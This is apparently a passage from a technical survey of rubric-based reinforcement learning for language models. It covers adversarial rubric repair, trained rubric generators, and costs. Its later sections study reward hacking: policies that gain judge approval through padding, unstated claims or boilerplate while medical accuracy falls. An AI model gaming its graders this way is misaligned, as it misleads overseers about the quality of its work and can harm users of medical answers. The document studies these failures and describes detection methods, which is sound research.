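On nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics from the full method picked the better answer 79.2% of the time, versus 76.0% for Zhang and colleagues' method. Without the test on the second pair, accuracy fell to 76.1%, so that test accounts for nearly all of the advantage. When the researchers trained three small policies with the rubrics, the differences were mostly small, ranging from −0.1 to +0.7 points on BiGGen Bench.

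*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for bad answers that get full marks. In each round, an attacking model writes an answer that passes every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, if the rubric checks only the name of the city, the answer might name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric until the answer fails at least one criterion. A reviewer then checks that the revision preserves the other valid requirements.

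This makes the rubric stricter without making it much longer. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. Accuracy on the same nine sets was 77.1%, but only 72.8% when the attacking model wrote ordinary passing answers without deliberate defects. Zhang and colleagues' method scored 74.0%, but the two studies used different models to write the rubrics, so their scores don't show which method is better.

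Rubric Armor can find loopholes before a policy exploits them. But if all the policy's answers are sound and one is more useful, there may be no defect to attack. Comparing strong answers is more likely to reveal the difference in that case.

### When criteria capture a stronger model's style

A model that writes criteria by comparing strong answers may base them on style more readily than on what makes the answers good. If the better answers come from one model, the criteria can end up requiring that model's headings, caveats or long lists.

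Zhang and colleagues found signs of this problem in conventional reward models, which learn from preferences without explicit criteria. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to the reward model's training data raised the policy's win rate from 26.8% to 30.7%, but left its HealthBench score at about 30%. They concluded that the reward model had learned superficial features that the judge favored. Rubrics refined with strong answers improved both measures and did better than training the policy to imitate Gemini's answers, which suggests that explicit criteria convey more than style.

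They don't remove the risk, though. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubrics from Zhang and colleagues' method, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 27.7% to 40.0%, but only from 28.9% to 31.9% after adjustment for length. Rubric Armor's gain shrank from 11.9 points to 4.7 after the same adjustment. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the gain from Zhang and colleagues' method was about seven points on both measures, so the extent of the problem varies between models.

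Using answers from several model families makes it less likely that one model's habits will become criteria. The developer can also test a proposed criterion by adding the feature it rewards to a strong answer, and keep the criterion only if the answer improves, as in the deposit example. A judge biased toward headings will rate an answer higher when headings are added, even if they don't improve it, so this test works best with a different judge from the one used in training.

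Comparing the policy's own answers avoids copying a stronger model's style, although the model that writes the criteria may still impose its own preferences. In one *DR Tulu* run, the policy's starting model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the criteria and judged answers against them. The average score rose by 4.4 points after 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 when GPT models did this work, so most of the improvement did not require a stronger model.

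### What the comparisons cost

The table estimates the extra work for each prompt from the published procedures.

| Method | Answers compared | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The two best in a pool of 16 | 16 answers and about 69 other calls, once |
| Li and colleagues | Two high scorers | One call to harden the rubric, then more criteria to judge |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Eight pairs | About nine calls at every visit, plus any new control answers |
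| *DR Tulu* | The whole current group | One long call at every step, plus judging the active criteria |
| *Rubrics on Trial* | Two pairs written for the test | At least seven calls per proposed criterion, plus checks, for up to ten rounds |
| Yang and colleagues | None; one attacking answer per round | Up to seven rounds of attack and repair |

Preparing rubrics before training can take a lot of computation. For 5,000 prompts, Zhang and colleagues' procedure would take about 345,000 calls to write and refine the rubrics, not counting those needed to generate the pool of answers. That is more than twice the 160,000 calls their training run used to judge answers, at one call per answer. The developer can reuse the finished rubrics in later runs without repeating the preparation.

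Scoring answers with RubricHub's long rubrics also takes many judge calls each time, with 240 needed for eight answers and 30 criteria. In *Rubrics on Trial*, refinement kept using more resources after accuracy had leveled off, which is a reason to limit the number of rounds.

A developer can avoid more comparisons by comparing answers only for prompts whose sampled answers all tie at a high score. At the 24.5% tie rate Chen and colleagues measured, this would avoid at least three quarters of the comparisons. It would miss some saturated criteria on prompts whose rewards still vary, but those prompts already provide a training signal.

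## Training the rubric writer alongside the model

The methods described so far use a fixed language model to write the new criteria. Some systems instead train the rubric writer alongside the policy, so that it can keep finding differences between answers as the policy improves.

With training, a small open model can replace a commercial one such as GPT-4.1 as the rubric generator. Training also gives the generator feedback that a prompted model lacks, because its reward is higher when its criteria separate the answers. In a typical design, the generator writes several rubrics for one prompt, the judge scores the same answers under each, and GRPO makes the rubrics with higher rewards more likely.

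Measuring how far apart a rubric's scores are is easy, but deciding which answer should score highest is much harder. Suppose a rubric gives four answers scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The standard deviation is 0.30, and it would be the same if the rubric assigned those scores in reverse order. Rewarding a rubric generator only for spread therefore doesn't teach it to rank answers correctly, so training also needs some other signal of which answers are better.

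### EvoLM: alternating every 50 steps

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, train a single copy of Qwen3-8B in both roles and switch roles every 50 steps. In a policy phase, the model writes one rubric and eight answers for each prompt, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B judge gives each answer an overall score. In a rubric phase, the model writes eight rubrics for each prompt, and the judge uses each one to score the same two answers. A rubric's reward is

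0.7 × (score of preferred answer − score of other answer) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, 0 if not)

A valid rubric that produces scores of 0.8 and 0.5 therefore earns 0.51. Without the format term, the share of valid rubrics fell from over 85% to 23%.

The main version needs no human preferences. It treats the policy's current answer as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier, which makes sense only while the policy is improving. If training has only made the answers longer or more formulaic, the generator earns reward for criteria that favor such answers. The policy then trains on those criteria, and no outside signal corrects the mistake.

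Training made the criteria more specific. One prompt was to find the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Without training, Qwen3-8B divided the weight equally among five steps, such as "Correctly calculates the maximum area". The trained generator put 80% of the weight on whether the answer is 144, which even a small judge can check. But the generator has to solve the problem first, and if it gets the answer wrong, its rubric will penalize correct answers.

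The policy averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks when it was trained together with the rubric generator, compared with 67.5% when an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the rubrics and 66.7% when GPT-4.1 did. Training the generator first and then freezing it gave 68.3%. The one-point gain from training the two together could be chance, since changing the size of the judge moved the average by up to 2.8 points in no clear pattern.

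The gain over the untrained generator also comes entirely from two coding benchmarks, and EvoLM's average on the other ten was slightly lower. On AlpacaEval, the suite's test of open-ended answers, EvoLM scored 42.2% and the untrained generator 45.9%. These results are weak support for a method meant for tasks without checkable answers.

### EvoRubrics: updating both at every step

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updates both the policy and the rubric generator at every training step. The policy writes four answers, the generator writes four rubrics, and the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer under every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the four rubrics. The two roles share a base model but have separate adapters (small sets of added weights), so training one role doesn't overwrite the other.

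A rubric's reward gives equal weight to four measures:

- the standard deviation of the scores it gives the four answers
- how much its criteria differ from one another in meaning
- how closely it resembles a human-written rubric, as rated by the judge
- how much the answers improve on the human rubric after the policy revises them using the generated one

The last two measures supply the direction, but they require a human rubric for every training prompt.

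On the hard portion of HealthBench, Qwen3-4B earned 36.6% of the available points with this method and 27.8% with static human rubrics. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 42.3% and 38.3%. Each experiment ran only once. With the smaller model, even an untrained generator beat the static human rubrics, so part of the gain may come from averaging over several fresh rubrics.

Ding and colleagues also tried a version without human rubrics. It scored 34.0% on HealthBench, but only 41.7% on a second set of medical questions, where the original model scored 56.0% and the full method 60.5%. Training on static human rubrics caused a similar drop, to 42.2%. Human criteria therefore helped the full method, but on their own they did not prevent narrow learning.

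Even with human rubrics as a guide, the generator can subtract points for content it should reward. One training prompt asks for urgent warning signs in severe throat swelling. A published rubric for it subtracts 7 points for listing signs such as stridor (noisy breathing from a narrowed airway) and 6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. These criteria could separate answers very well while training the policy to leave out the information the patient most needs.

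### EvoRubric: a permanent base with evolving additions

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a base rubric throughout training to protect the original requirements. The starting model writes this rubric in advance, usually with five to eight criteria. During training, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, then reads them and proposes four sets of new criteria. EvoRubric stores up to ten of these new criteria for each prompt in a separate pool and drops any that saturate.

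In one example, the base rubric for a question about storing insulin gives 28 days as the general limit for opened insulin. One answer gives a limit of 56 days for insulin degludec. The generator turns this into a criterion that rewards answers for giving storage times for each type of insulin.

A frozen copy of the starting model first rejects proposals that it considers false, impossible to check, repetitive or trivial, or that merely reward length or formatting. A larger frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scores the answers. Leaving aside penalties for excess length and too many criteria, a set of proposals earns

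v + vd + v × max(0, ρ)

where v is the share of proposals that pass the check, d is the share of those that separate the answers, and ρ is the correlation between this set's scores and the average scores from the other sets. If all four proposals pass, three separate the answers and ρ is 0.6, the reward is 1 + 0.75 + 0.6 = 2.35.

The correlation gives training a direction without human labels, but the sets can agree without being correct. All four come from one model, so a shared preference, such as for confident wording, would raise ρ. Only the set with the highest ρ can add criteria to the pool, and only if its ρ exceeds 0.2.

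The policy's reward combines its score on the base rubric with its score on the added criteria. Guan and colleagues trained each policy three times and judged the tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training. The table gives averages on five medical, writing and science benchmarks.

| Rubric used in training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Additions from an untrained generator | 53.19 | 59.07 |
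| Additions from the trained generator | 56.28 | 61.13 |

These are the strongest results for training a generator on open-ended tasks. Removing the generator's reward while keeping the rest of the method lowered Qwen3-8B's HealthBench score from 45.13 to 41.58, a loss of more than half the gain over a static rubric.

After four passes through the data, human reviewers judged 5.1% of the stored criteria invalid in the run with the validity check, compared with 39.1% in a run without it. But the share in the run with the check had risen from 1.1% after the first pass. The checking model stays fixed while the generator trains against it, so the generator may gradually learn which invalid criteria the checking model misses.

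### How RACE decides when to train the generator

EvoLM gives the generator as many steps as the policy, whether or not the rubrics need work. RACE, the method from Chen and colleagues, uses the same policy and judge models but lets the scores determine when to switch. At each policy step, it finds the share of groups with a high mean reward and a spread of at most 0.06. It then updates a running average:

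new average = α × current share + (1 − α) × old average

When the average reaches 40%, RACE starts training the generator. The average restarts from zero after each rubric phase, so a single saturated batch is unlikely to trigger a switch. If α were 0.1 and 60% of groups were saturated at every step, RACE would switch after 11 steps.

During a rubric phase, RACE compares the generator's mean reward over the last five steps with its mean over the five before. If the improvement is 0.005 or less, policy training resumes. Each phase lasts at least ten steps because the comparison needs that much data.

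RACE also adjusts both triggers toward target lengths of 25 steps for policy phases and 12 for rubric phases, so saturation alone doesn't determine when it switches. If recent policy phases have averaged more than 25 steps, RACE lowers the 40% threshold so the next switch comes sooner. If rubric phases run too long, it raises the improvement required to continue them.

RACE's changing threshold makes the phase lengths hard to interpret. Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that rewards were saturating sooner, but phases averaging 27 steps would also cause RACE to lower its threshold, which would shorten later phases even if saturation had not changed.

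### The cached pairs and the margin reward

The generator trains on groups of answers that RACE set aside because their scores were too close, even though their texts varied. From each group, RACE caches the highest-scoring answer as the better one and the lowest-scoring as the worse one, along with the score gap. (Equation 10 prints "argmin" for the better answer, which would select the lowest score, but Algorithm 1 has "argmax", which fits the rest of the method.) The cache holds up to 2,048 pairs and discards the oldest first.

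For each cached pair, the generator reads only the prompt and writes eight rubrics. The judge scores both answers under each rubric, and the rubric's reward is

new gap / max(|old gap|, 0.05), limited to the range −1 to 1

where each gap is the score of the "better" answer minus the score of the "worse" one. The table gives some examples.

| Old gap | New gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 |
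| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0 | −0.05 | −1 |

Dividing by the old gap keeps pairs with large differences from dominating. But a rubric then earns full marks for reproducing an old gap of 0.20 and nothing extra for widening it. Widening the old gap therefore increases the reward only when that gap was below 0.05.

12.19% of rewards reached either limit, so by the formula, nearly nine in ten rubrics separated their pair by less than the old gap or 0.05, whichever was larger. Some shrinkage is expected, because the old gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of eight scores and so tends to include judge errors.

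### When the cached answers tie

If all eight answers have the same score, RACE uses a fixed rule to break the tie, so the choice of the "better" answer is arbitrary.

Suppose the rule labels the first answer better and the second worse. If a new rubric scores the first answer 0.05 lower than the second because of a real flaw, the rubric gets −1, the lowest possible reward. If the second answer had the flaw instead, the rubric would get 1. When the order of the answers is unrelated to their quality, these rewards average to zero over many prompts, which is also what a useless rubric gets for leaving every pair tied.

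Exact ties therefore don't consistently reward the generator for writing more discriminating criteria, even though they are the clearest cases of saturation. They still add noise, because GRPO turns the differences between the eight rubrics' rewards into a full-strength update. Near ties can be just as misleading, because if one of eight equally good answers loses a point through a judge error, the generator earns reward for criteria that repeat the error.

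Chen and colleagues report that only 5.23% of pairs were near-tied, with an old gap below 0.025, which would make the problem minor. This figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that 24.5% of all groups tied exactly. Each of those groups has an old gap of zero and should enter the cache unless RACE's cutoff flags its answers as near-copies, which it rarely does. RACE is also designed to set aside only 20% of groups, so exact ties should make up a large share of the cache. The 5.23% comes from a subsample, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they selected it.

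A developer could leave exact ties out of the cache or have an independent judge choose the better answer first. Another option is to train on pairs with known preferences. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) does this, giving the rubric generator a reward of 1 if its rubric scores the preferred answer higher and 0 if the scores tie or favor the other answer.

### What RACE achieved

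After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM. It scored higher on all eight, but more than half of the average gain came from BBH, a set of logic and language puzzles, and PopQA, a trivia test. RACE's results cover three runs, while the EvoLM figures come from the EvoLM paper.

All eight benchmarks have checkable answers. The comparison leaves out four of EvoLM's twelve benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, so it provides little evidence about the open-ended tasks that people use rubrics for.

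The table compares versions of RACE with different schedules or settings. The RewardBench 2 scores are for the generator's rubrics, not the policy's answers.

| Version | Eight benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| Random phase lengths | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| Fixed 50-step phases, still filtering groups | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Target phase lengths of 10 and 5 steps | 71.4 | not reported |
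| Target of 10% of groups set aside | 71.4 | not reported |

With fixed phases, the policy did no better than EvoLM's. This suggests that the timing of the switches matters and that filtering groups isn't enough. EvoLM already discards exactly tied groups and samples replacements, so removing exact ties can't explain RACE's advantage.

But nearly all of the gain disappears in the last two rows, which keep the saturation and plateau triggers and change only the targets. Either the method needs careful tuning or the score of 73.0 is partly due to a lucky choice of settings. Copying the triggers alone probably won't give a developer the same improvement.

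As the earlier counts showed, RACE didn't eliminate ties, and the mean reward spread still shrank from 0.073 to 0.064 despite 200 generator updates. It might have shrunk faster without them, but the decline is consistent with the generator learning little from the cached ties.

### What it costs

The table shows the number of judge calls per prompt, assuming that each call scores one answer under one set of criteria. The figures for Ding and colleagues and Guan and colleagues are estimates based on their published procedures.

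| Method | Calls to score the policy's answers | Extra calls to train the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted generator, 8 answers | 8 | 0 |
| EvoLM, 8 answers | 8 | 16 per prompt in a rubric phase |
| RACE, 8 answers | 8 | 16 per prompt in a rubric phase |
| Ding and colleagues, 4 answers | 16 | 24 |
| Guan and colleagues, 8 answers | 48 | One check per proposed criterion |

Ding and colleagues count 16 calls per prompt for scoring answers, compared with 4 for a static rubric. Their method uses another 24 calls to compare the four rubrics with the human rubric and to score the original and revised answers against the human rubric. Training took 60.5 hours instead of 33.9, an increase of 78%.

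For 500 policy updates with 64 prompts each, a prompted generator requires 256,000 judge calls. Training the generator raises the total to about 461,000 in RACE, which updates it 200 times, and to 768,000 in EvoLM, which updates it 500 times. RACE's clearest advantage over EvoLM may be that it needs 40% fewer judge calls, since this doesn't depend on small differences in benchmark scores.

### When to train a generator instead of prompting one

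Avoiding the fees of a commercial model is rarely a good enough reason to train the rubric writer. Guan and colleagues paid about $186 per training run for GPT-4.1 to write evolving criteria. The HealthBench score was 39.53 with an untrained Qwen3-8B generator, 42.25 with GPT-4.1 and 45.13 with their trained generator. In a blind comparison on 50 medical prompts, human reviewers preferred the answers of the model trained with that generator on 24 prompts and those of the model trained with GPT-4.1's criteria on 19. The answers of the first model were more concise and relevant but somewhat less complete.

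Prompting a strong model also works well for ranking existing answers. In tests by Yang and colleagues, rubrics from a single prompt to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 63.9–68.5% for rubrics from three trained 8-billion-parameter generators. Their size put the trained generators at a disadvantage, but a developer choosing between these options would face the same tradeoff.

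Training a rubric generator is more worthwhile if the developer can reuse it. With rubrics from EvoLM's finished generator, Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 46.9%, each about a point higher than with GPT-4.1's rubrics. But the benefit depends on the judge. Training the generator raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 39.7% to 62.4% when Qwen3-8B applied the rubrics, but accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.7% when Mistral-7B applied them.

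The generator also benefits from training on example rubrics before reinforcement learning. In *GenRubric* (2026), models trained this way reached rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.46 in a test of rubric quality, while two base models without this step reached only 0.28 and 0.26.

Most of all, the developer needs a trustworthy way to tell which answer is better. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) warns that a generator and a policy that share weights can adapt to each other and inflate scores without improving the work. It therefore trains its generator to rank attempts at a subtask by whether they actually succeeded. When success can't be checked this way, developers can use human preferences instead, but these don't guarantee good criteria. Liu and Wang found that reinforcement learning on preference pairs made their generator's rubrics better at picking the preferred answer but less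 faithful to expert rubrics.

For a single run, prompting a strong model to write the rubric is the sensible default. Training a rubric generator is worthwhile if a developer has reliable comparisons, expects to reuse the generator and finds that criteria from a prompted model keep saturating. Without reliable comparisons, the generator may learn to write criteria that give answers different scores without learning which answers are better.

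## Checking that new score differences reflect quality

A developer can always make tied answers score differently, for example, by adding random numbers to the rewards. The new differences help training only if the better answer usually gets the higher score.

### What subdividing adds to the ranking

*RuACT* tests this directly for the narrower "child" criteria it makes from saturated ones. The researchers sampled 300 new groups of eight answers and calculated each answer's reward without the children, with them, and with them shuffled so that they no longer matched. An independent judge model then rated the answers without seeing the rewards.

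Agreement is the share of answer pairs that the reward and the judge put in the same order. A pair with equal rewards counts as half right, and pairs that the judge rated equal are excluded. The last column is an estimate of agreement without the half credit for ties.

| Criteria used for the reward | Pairs given different rewards | Agreement with the judge | Agreement on separated pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
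| Original | 65.92% | 57.74% | about 62% |
| With matched children | 88.85% | 60.77% | about 62% |
| With shuffled children | 90.44% | 53.62% | about 54% |

The matched children separated 23 more pairs in every 100, but agreement rose by only three points. If they left the order of the other pairs unchanged, they ordered about 63% of the newly separated pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. That is about as accurate as the original criteria, so the gain is real but small. More than a third of the new differences give the worse answer the higher score, and in a group that would otherwise tie, GRPO also scales these errors up to full-strength updates.

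The shuffled children separated the most pairs and agreed least with the judge. Random guesses on tied pairs wouldn't lower agreement, because ties already earn half credit. The shuffled children must therefore have reversed some pairs that the original criteria had ordered correctly. A developer who chose criteria only by how many pairs they separate would have picked the shuffled children.

### Good rankings can still train a poor policy

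Agreement on a fixed set of answers isn't enough either. For several rewards, Chen and colleagues compared how well each ranked the fixed answers in RewardBench 2 with the average score of the policy trained on it. Skywork-RM-V2 is a conventional reward model that gives a single score without a rubric. Rubric-ARM trains a rubric writer and a judge on human preferences.

| Training reward | RewardBench 2 | Trained policy, eight benchmarks |
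|---|---|---|
| Skywork-RM-V2 | 86.4 | 63.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 56.1 | 70.8 |
| RACE | 49.2 | 73.0 |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 71.0 |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 70.1 |

The reward model ranked answers best by a wide margin but trained the worst policy. This one result doesn't show that accurate rankings are harmful. Across the seven rewards with scores for both ranking accuracy and policy quality, the correlation between the two is −0.72, but it becomes +0.28 when the reward model is excluded.

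Chen and colleagues suggest that a reward model's skill on a static test doesn't carry over to scoring a policy whose answers keep changing. Benchmark answers can differ in obvious ways, while training compares eight attempts by the same policy. Training also pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, so the policy can find the reward model's mistakes even if they are rare in a benchmark.

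About three fifths of the gap between the reward model's policy and RACE's comes from two sets of logic and reasoning puzzles, ZebraLogic and BBH. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the two policies scored almost the same (95.6 and 95.9). The reward model may have given higher scores to answers that read well than to answers with the careful working that puzzles need.

The comparison also omits Qwen3-8B's score before training. That score may already have been around 70, in which case training with the weak rubrics had little effect and training with the reward model lowered the score. The baseline scores come from earlier publications, so differences in training setup could also have contributed to the gap. Whatever the cause, a developer should test a reward on recent answers from the policy in training, and then test the policy itself.

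### Gaining points while getting worse

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward without doing the intended task better. With rubrics, this can happen when the judge passes answers that don't meet the criteria, or when the criteria leave out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two cases.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts and, separately, on science prompts. For each set of prompts, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as judge and one with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the answers against the same rubrics. Because the answers and criteria were identical, any gap between the original and new scores came from the judges.

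Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to pass and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that all three models reject / weight of all newly passed criteria

| Prompts | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

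The rate covers only new passes, so 65% doesn't mean that most of the policy's points were undeserved. The rate can also rise just because the policy runs out of real improvements, though that is still a reason to stop training. It also climbed by about 25 percentage points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The rates for GPT-OSS-120B may be too high, because some of its apparent errors could be mistakes by the three reference models. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, it agreed with the experts about as well as the reference models did.

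Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 undeserved passes by cause. In 36.0%, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer never stated. In the other 29.4%, the judge accepted an answer that gave only a related idea or the right general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Making criteria harder by adding more requirements to each one therefore risks more errors of the most common kind.

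To find gaps in the rubric, the researchers had the three reference models compare answers from before and after training. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. These figures come from the run with the better judge, so judge errors can't explain most of the reversal.

| Quality, scored from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
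|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

Answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more claims, including more false ones. About 90% of these rubrics' weight rewards an answer for containing something, so adding material was usually the easiest way to gain points.

The comparison without a rubric may have exaggerated the decline, because the models were instructed to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer over a long list with several errors. But a loss of accuracy in medical advice is serious even if the overall score overstates the decline.

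The policy's HealthBench score rose for most of the run and then held steady, even though the models preferred the untrained policy when judging without a rubric. A better HealthBench score can't rule out this kind of decline, because 76.1% of the weight in the benchmark's own rubrics rewards the presence of content.

### When saturation comes from gaming

A criterion can look saturated because the policy has learned to meet it or because the policy has found wording that satisfies the judge. *Rubric Dropout* shows how much these can differ. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and the average reward on the training prompts reached 98%. With 16 answers per group, an unsaturated criterion loses at least 1/16 of its points, so an average loss of 2% means that at most 32% of the rubric weight was on unsaturated criteria and at least 68% was on saturated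 ones.

When the researchers tested the policy on HealthBench's hard prompts at step 600, GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, marked 87.7% of the criteria as met, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked only 48.7%. The overall score from Claude had peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. These results show that the training judge's approval had stopped being good evidence of quality. They don't show how many of the saturated training criteria were false passes, because the test used new prompts with different rubrics.

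Harder criteria are the wrong fix if the judge passed answers that never met the original requirement. A narrower version adds detail to something the policy hasn't learned, and the same judge may pass answers that don't meet it either.

The developer can recognize gaming by saving answers from early in training and comparing them with current answers to the same prompts. A lenient judge gives undeserved passes from the start, whereas gaming makes them more common over time. Also comparing the answers without the rubric helps identify the cause.

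| Stronger judge, same rubric | Judges without the rubric | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects many of the new passes | Prefer the earlier answers | The policy exploits the judge | Return to an earlier checkpoint and change the judge |
| Confirms the new passes | Prefer the earlier answers | The rubric omits or underweights something | Add criteria for what got worse |
| Rejects many of the new passes | Prefer the current answers | The policy has improved, but less than its reward suggests | Change the judge before changing the criteria |
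| Confirms the new passes | Prefer the current answers | The policy has learned the criteria | Write harder criteria if the answers still differ in quality |

Reading the answers can also reveal gaming. In the science run without dropout, late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a check that needs no judge at all. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The developer then calculates how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric:

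gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write when shown it. Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference models' rubric score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while the training reward kept rising. But the gap measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal faults in the rubric.

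A developer can test such warning signs on a training run where they already know when reward hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the judge known biases, which lets them identify when the policy begins to exploit one. They use this setup to study an agent that looks through training logs for the point where hacking begins.

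### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* also proposes a partial remedy, which is to leave out a random share of a prompt's criteria at each step, usually 30–50%, and score every answer in the group on the rest. A stock phrase or layout that satisfies one criterion then earns points only on the steps that include that criterion. The method adds no judge calls.

The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on prompts outside the training set. The first two score columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

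| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 50% dropout | Best checkpoint without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 28.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 23.2 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 43.7 | 63.2 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping a run without dropout at its best checkpoint would have given a higher score in every row. The best checkpoint's score is slightly inflated because it is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, but that can't explain the science gaps of 10 to 20 points. A developer who can run a stronger judge every 20 steps should use it to decide when to stop. Dropout is more useful as extra protection, or when such a judge is too expensive.

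The medical gains are also uncertain. The three-point gain for Qwen3-4B is the largest in medicine, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The science results are more convincing because dropout helped at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, because if only one is removed, a near-duplicate can keep rewarding the same shortcut. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the 2.8 compares the later of each method's two medical runs of Qwen3-4B. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

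Neither version restores a signal that saturation has removed. Leaving out informative criteria can also create ties. If only two criteria in a long rubric are informative, dropping half the criteria removes both about a quarter of the time.

The researchers also tried a simplified version of POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which answers differ. It scored 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 for ordinary training, and had a larger share of undeserved passes. They suggest that the criteria with the most variation may be the ones the policy is learning to game. This was a single run, and the 1.2-point deficit is smaller than the difference between the two dropout runs above. Still, the result is a reason to check high-variation criteria for undeserved passes before giving them more weight.

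Dropout leaves flaws in the criteria themselves untouched. *Rubric Armor* repairs such flaws before training, so a developer can use the two methods together.

### Checks to run on new criteria

New criteria should be tested on fresh answers, because they look best on the answers that inspired them. Tian and colleagues followed 940 of RARE's updates to video-script rubrics. The replacement criteria gave different scores to the original eight scripts in 72.0% of cases. That share fell to 52.6% on eight new scripts from the end of the first pass through the data, and to 43.0% by the end of training. Some of that fall reflects better scripts, but a developer who measured only the original ones would have overestimated how long the new criteria stay useful.

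The developer can use the same fresh answers to check whether higher scores go to better answers. This involves taking one newly separated pair from each of many prompts and asking an independent judge which answer is better. If the criteria favor the better answer 63% of the time, as the *RuACT* figures suggest, about 115 pairs give an 80% chance of distinguishing the criteria from random guessing. Several pairs from one group would provide less evidence because they share answers.

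This judge should come from a different model family than both the training judge and the model that wrote the criteria. In the video-script experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote the replacement criteria and a Qwen model scored the scripts during training, so Claude Sonnet 5 was the more independent of the two models that later compared scripts. For each of 596 requests, both models read one script from RARE's flaw-based version and one from training with static rubrics, without knowing which was which. Both preferred the flaw-based version more often for all three kinds of video, and over 80% of their preferences stayed the same when the scripts swapped order.

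At least one comparison should be made without the rubric and include answers from both an earlier checkpoint and a run with the old criteria. Judges should be told to assess accuracy and usefulness without favoring long or short answers. Recording answer lengths helps show whether the new criteria mainly reward extra material.

Human preferences guard against errors that all the models share, and the sample can be small if the effect is large. Tian and colleagues asked five computer science doctoral students to compare 60 pairs of scripts, with three ratings for each pair. The majority preferred the flaw-based version in 38 pairs and the static one in 13, and the other nine had no winner. Counting each of those nine as half a win gives the flaw-based version a win rate of 70.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60.0% to 80.8%. This is good evidence that the flaw-based scripts were better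 for ordinary readers. But the scripts came from one training run for each kind of video. Screenwriters might also have judged them differently, and medical answers would need medical raters.

The developer should also retest criteria that have been replaced. When Tian and colleagues applied their replaced criteria to new scripts, 86.6% of the scripts got full marks on them at the end of the first pass and 90.4% at the end of training, so the policy wasn't steadily getting worse at meeting them. About one script in ten still missed something, and without a matching run that kept the old criteria, it is unclear whether replacing them was the cause. The developer should retest safety criteria individually, because an average can hide the loss of one rare but vital requirement.

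The evaluation rubric has to stay fixed while the training rubric changes. Otherwise a falling score could mean either worse answers or stricter criteria. Tian and colleagues used the same twelve measures throughout. The rubric writer should never see the evaluation rubric, or it may copy those criteria into the training rubric.

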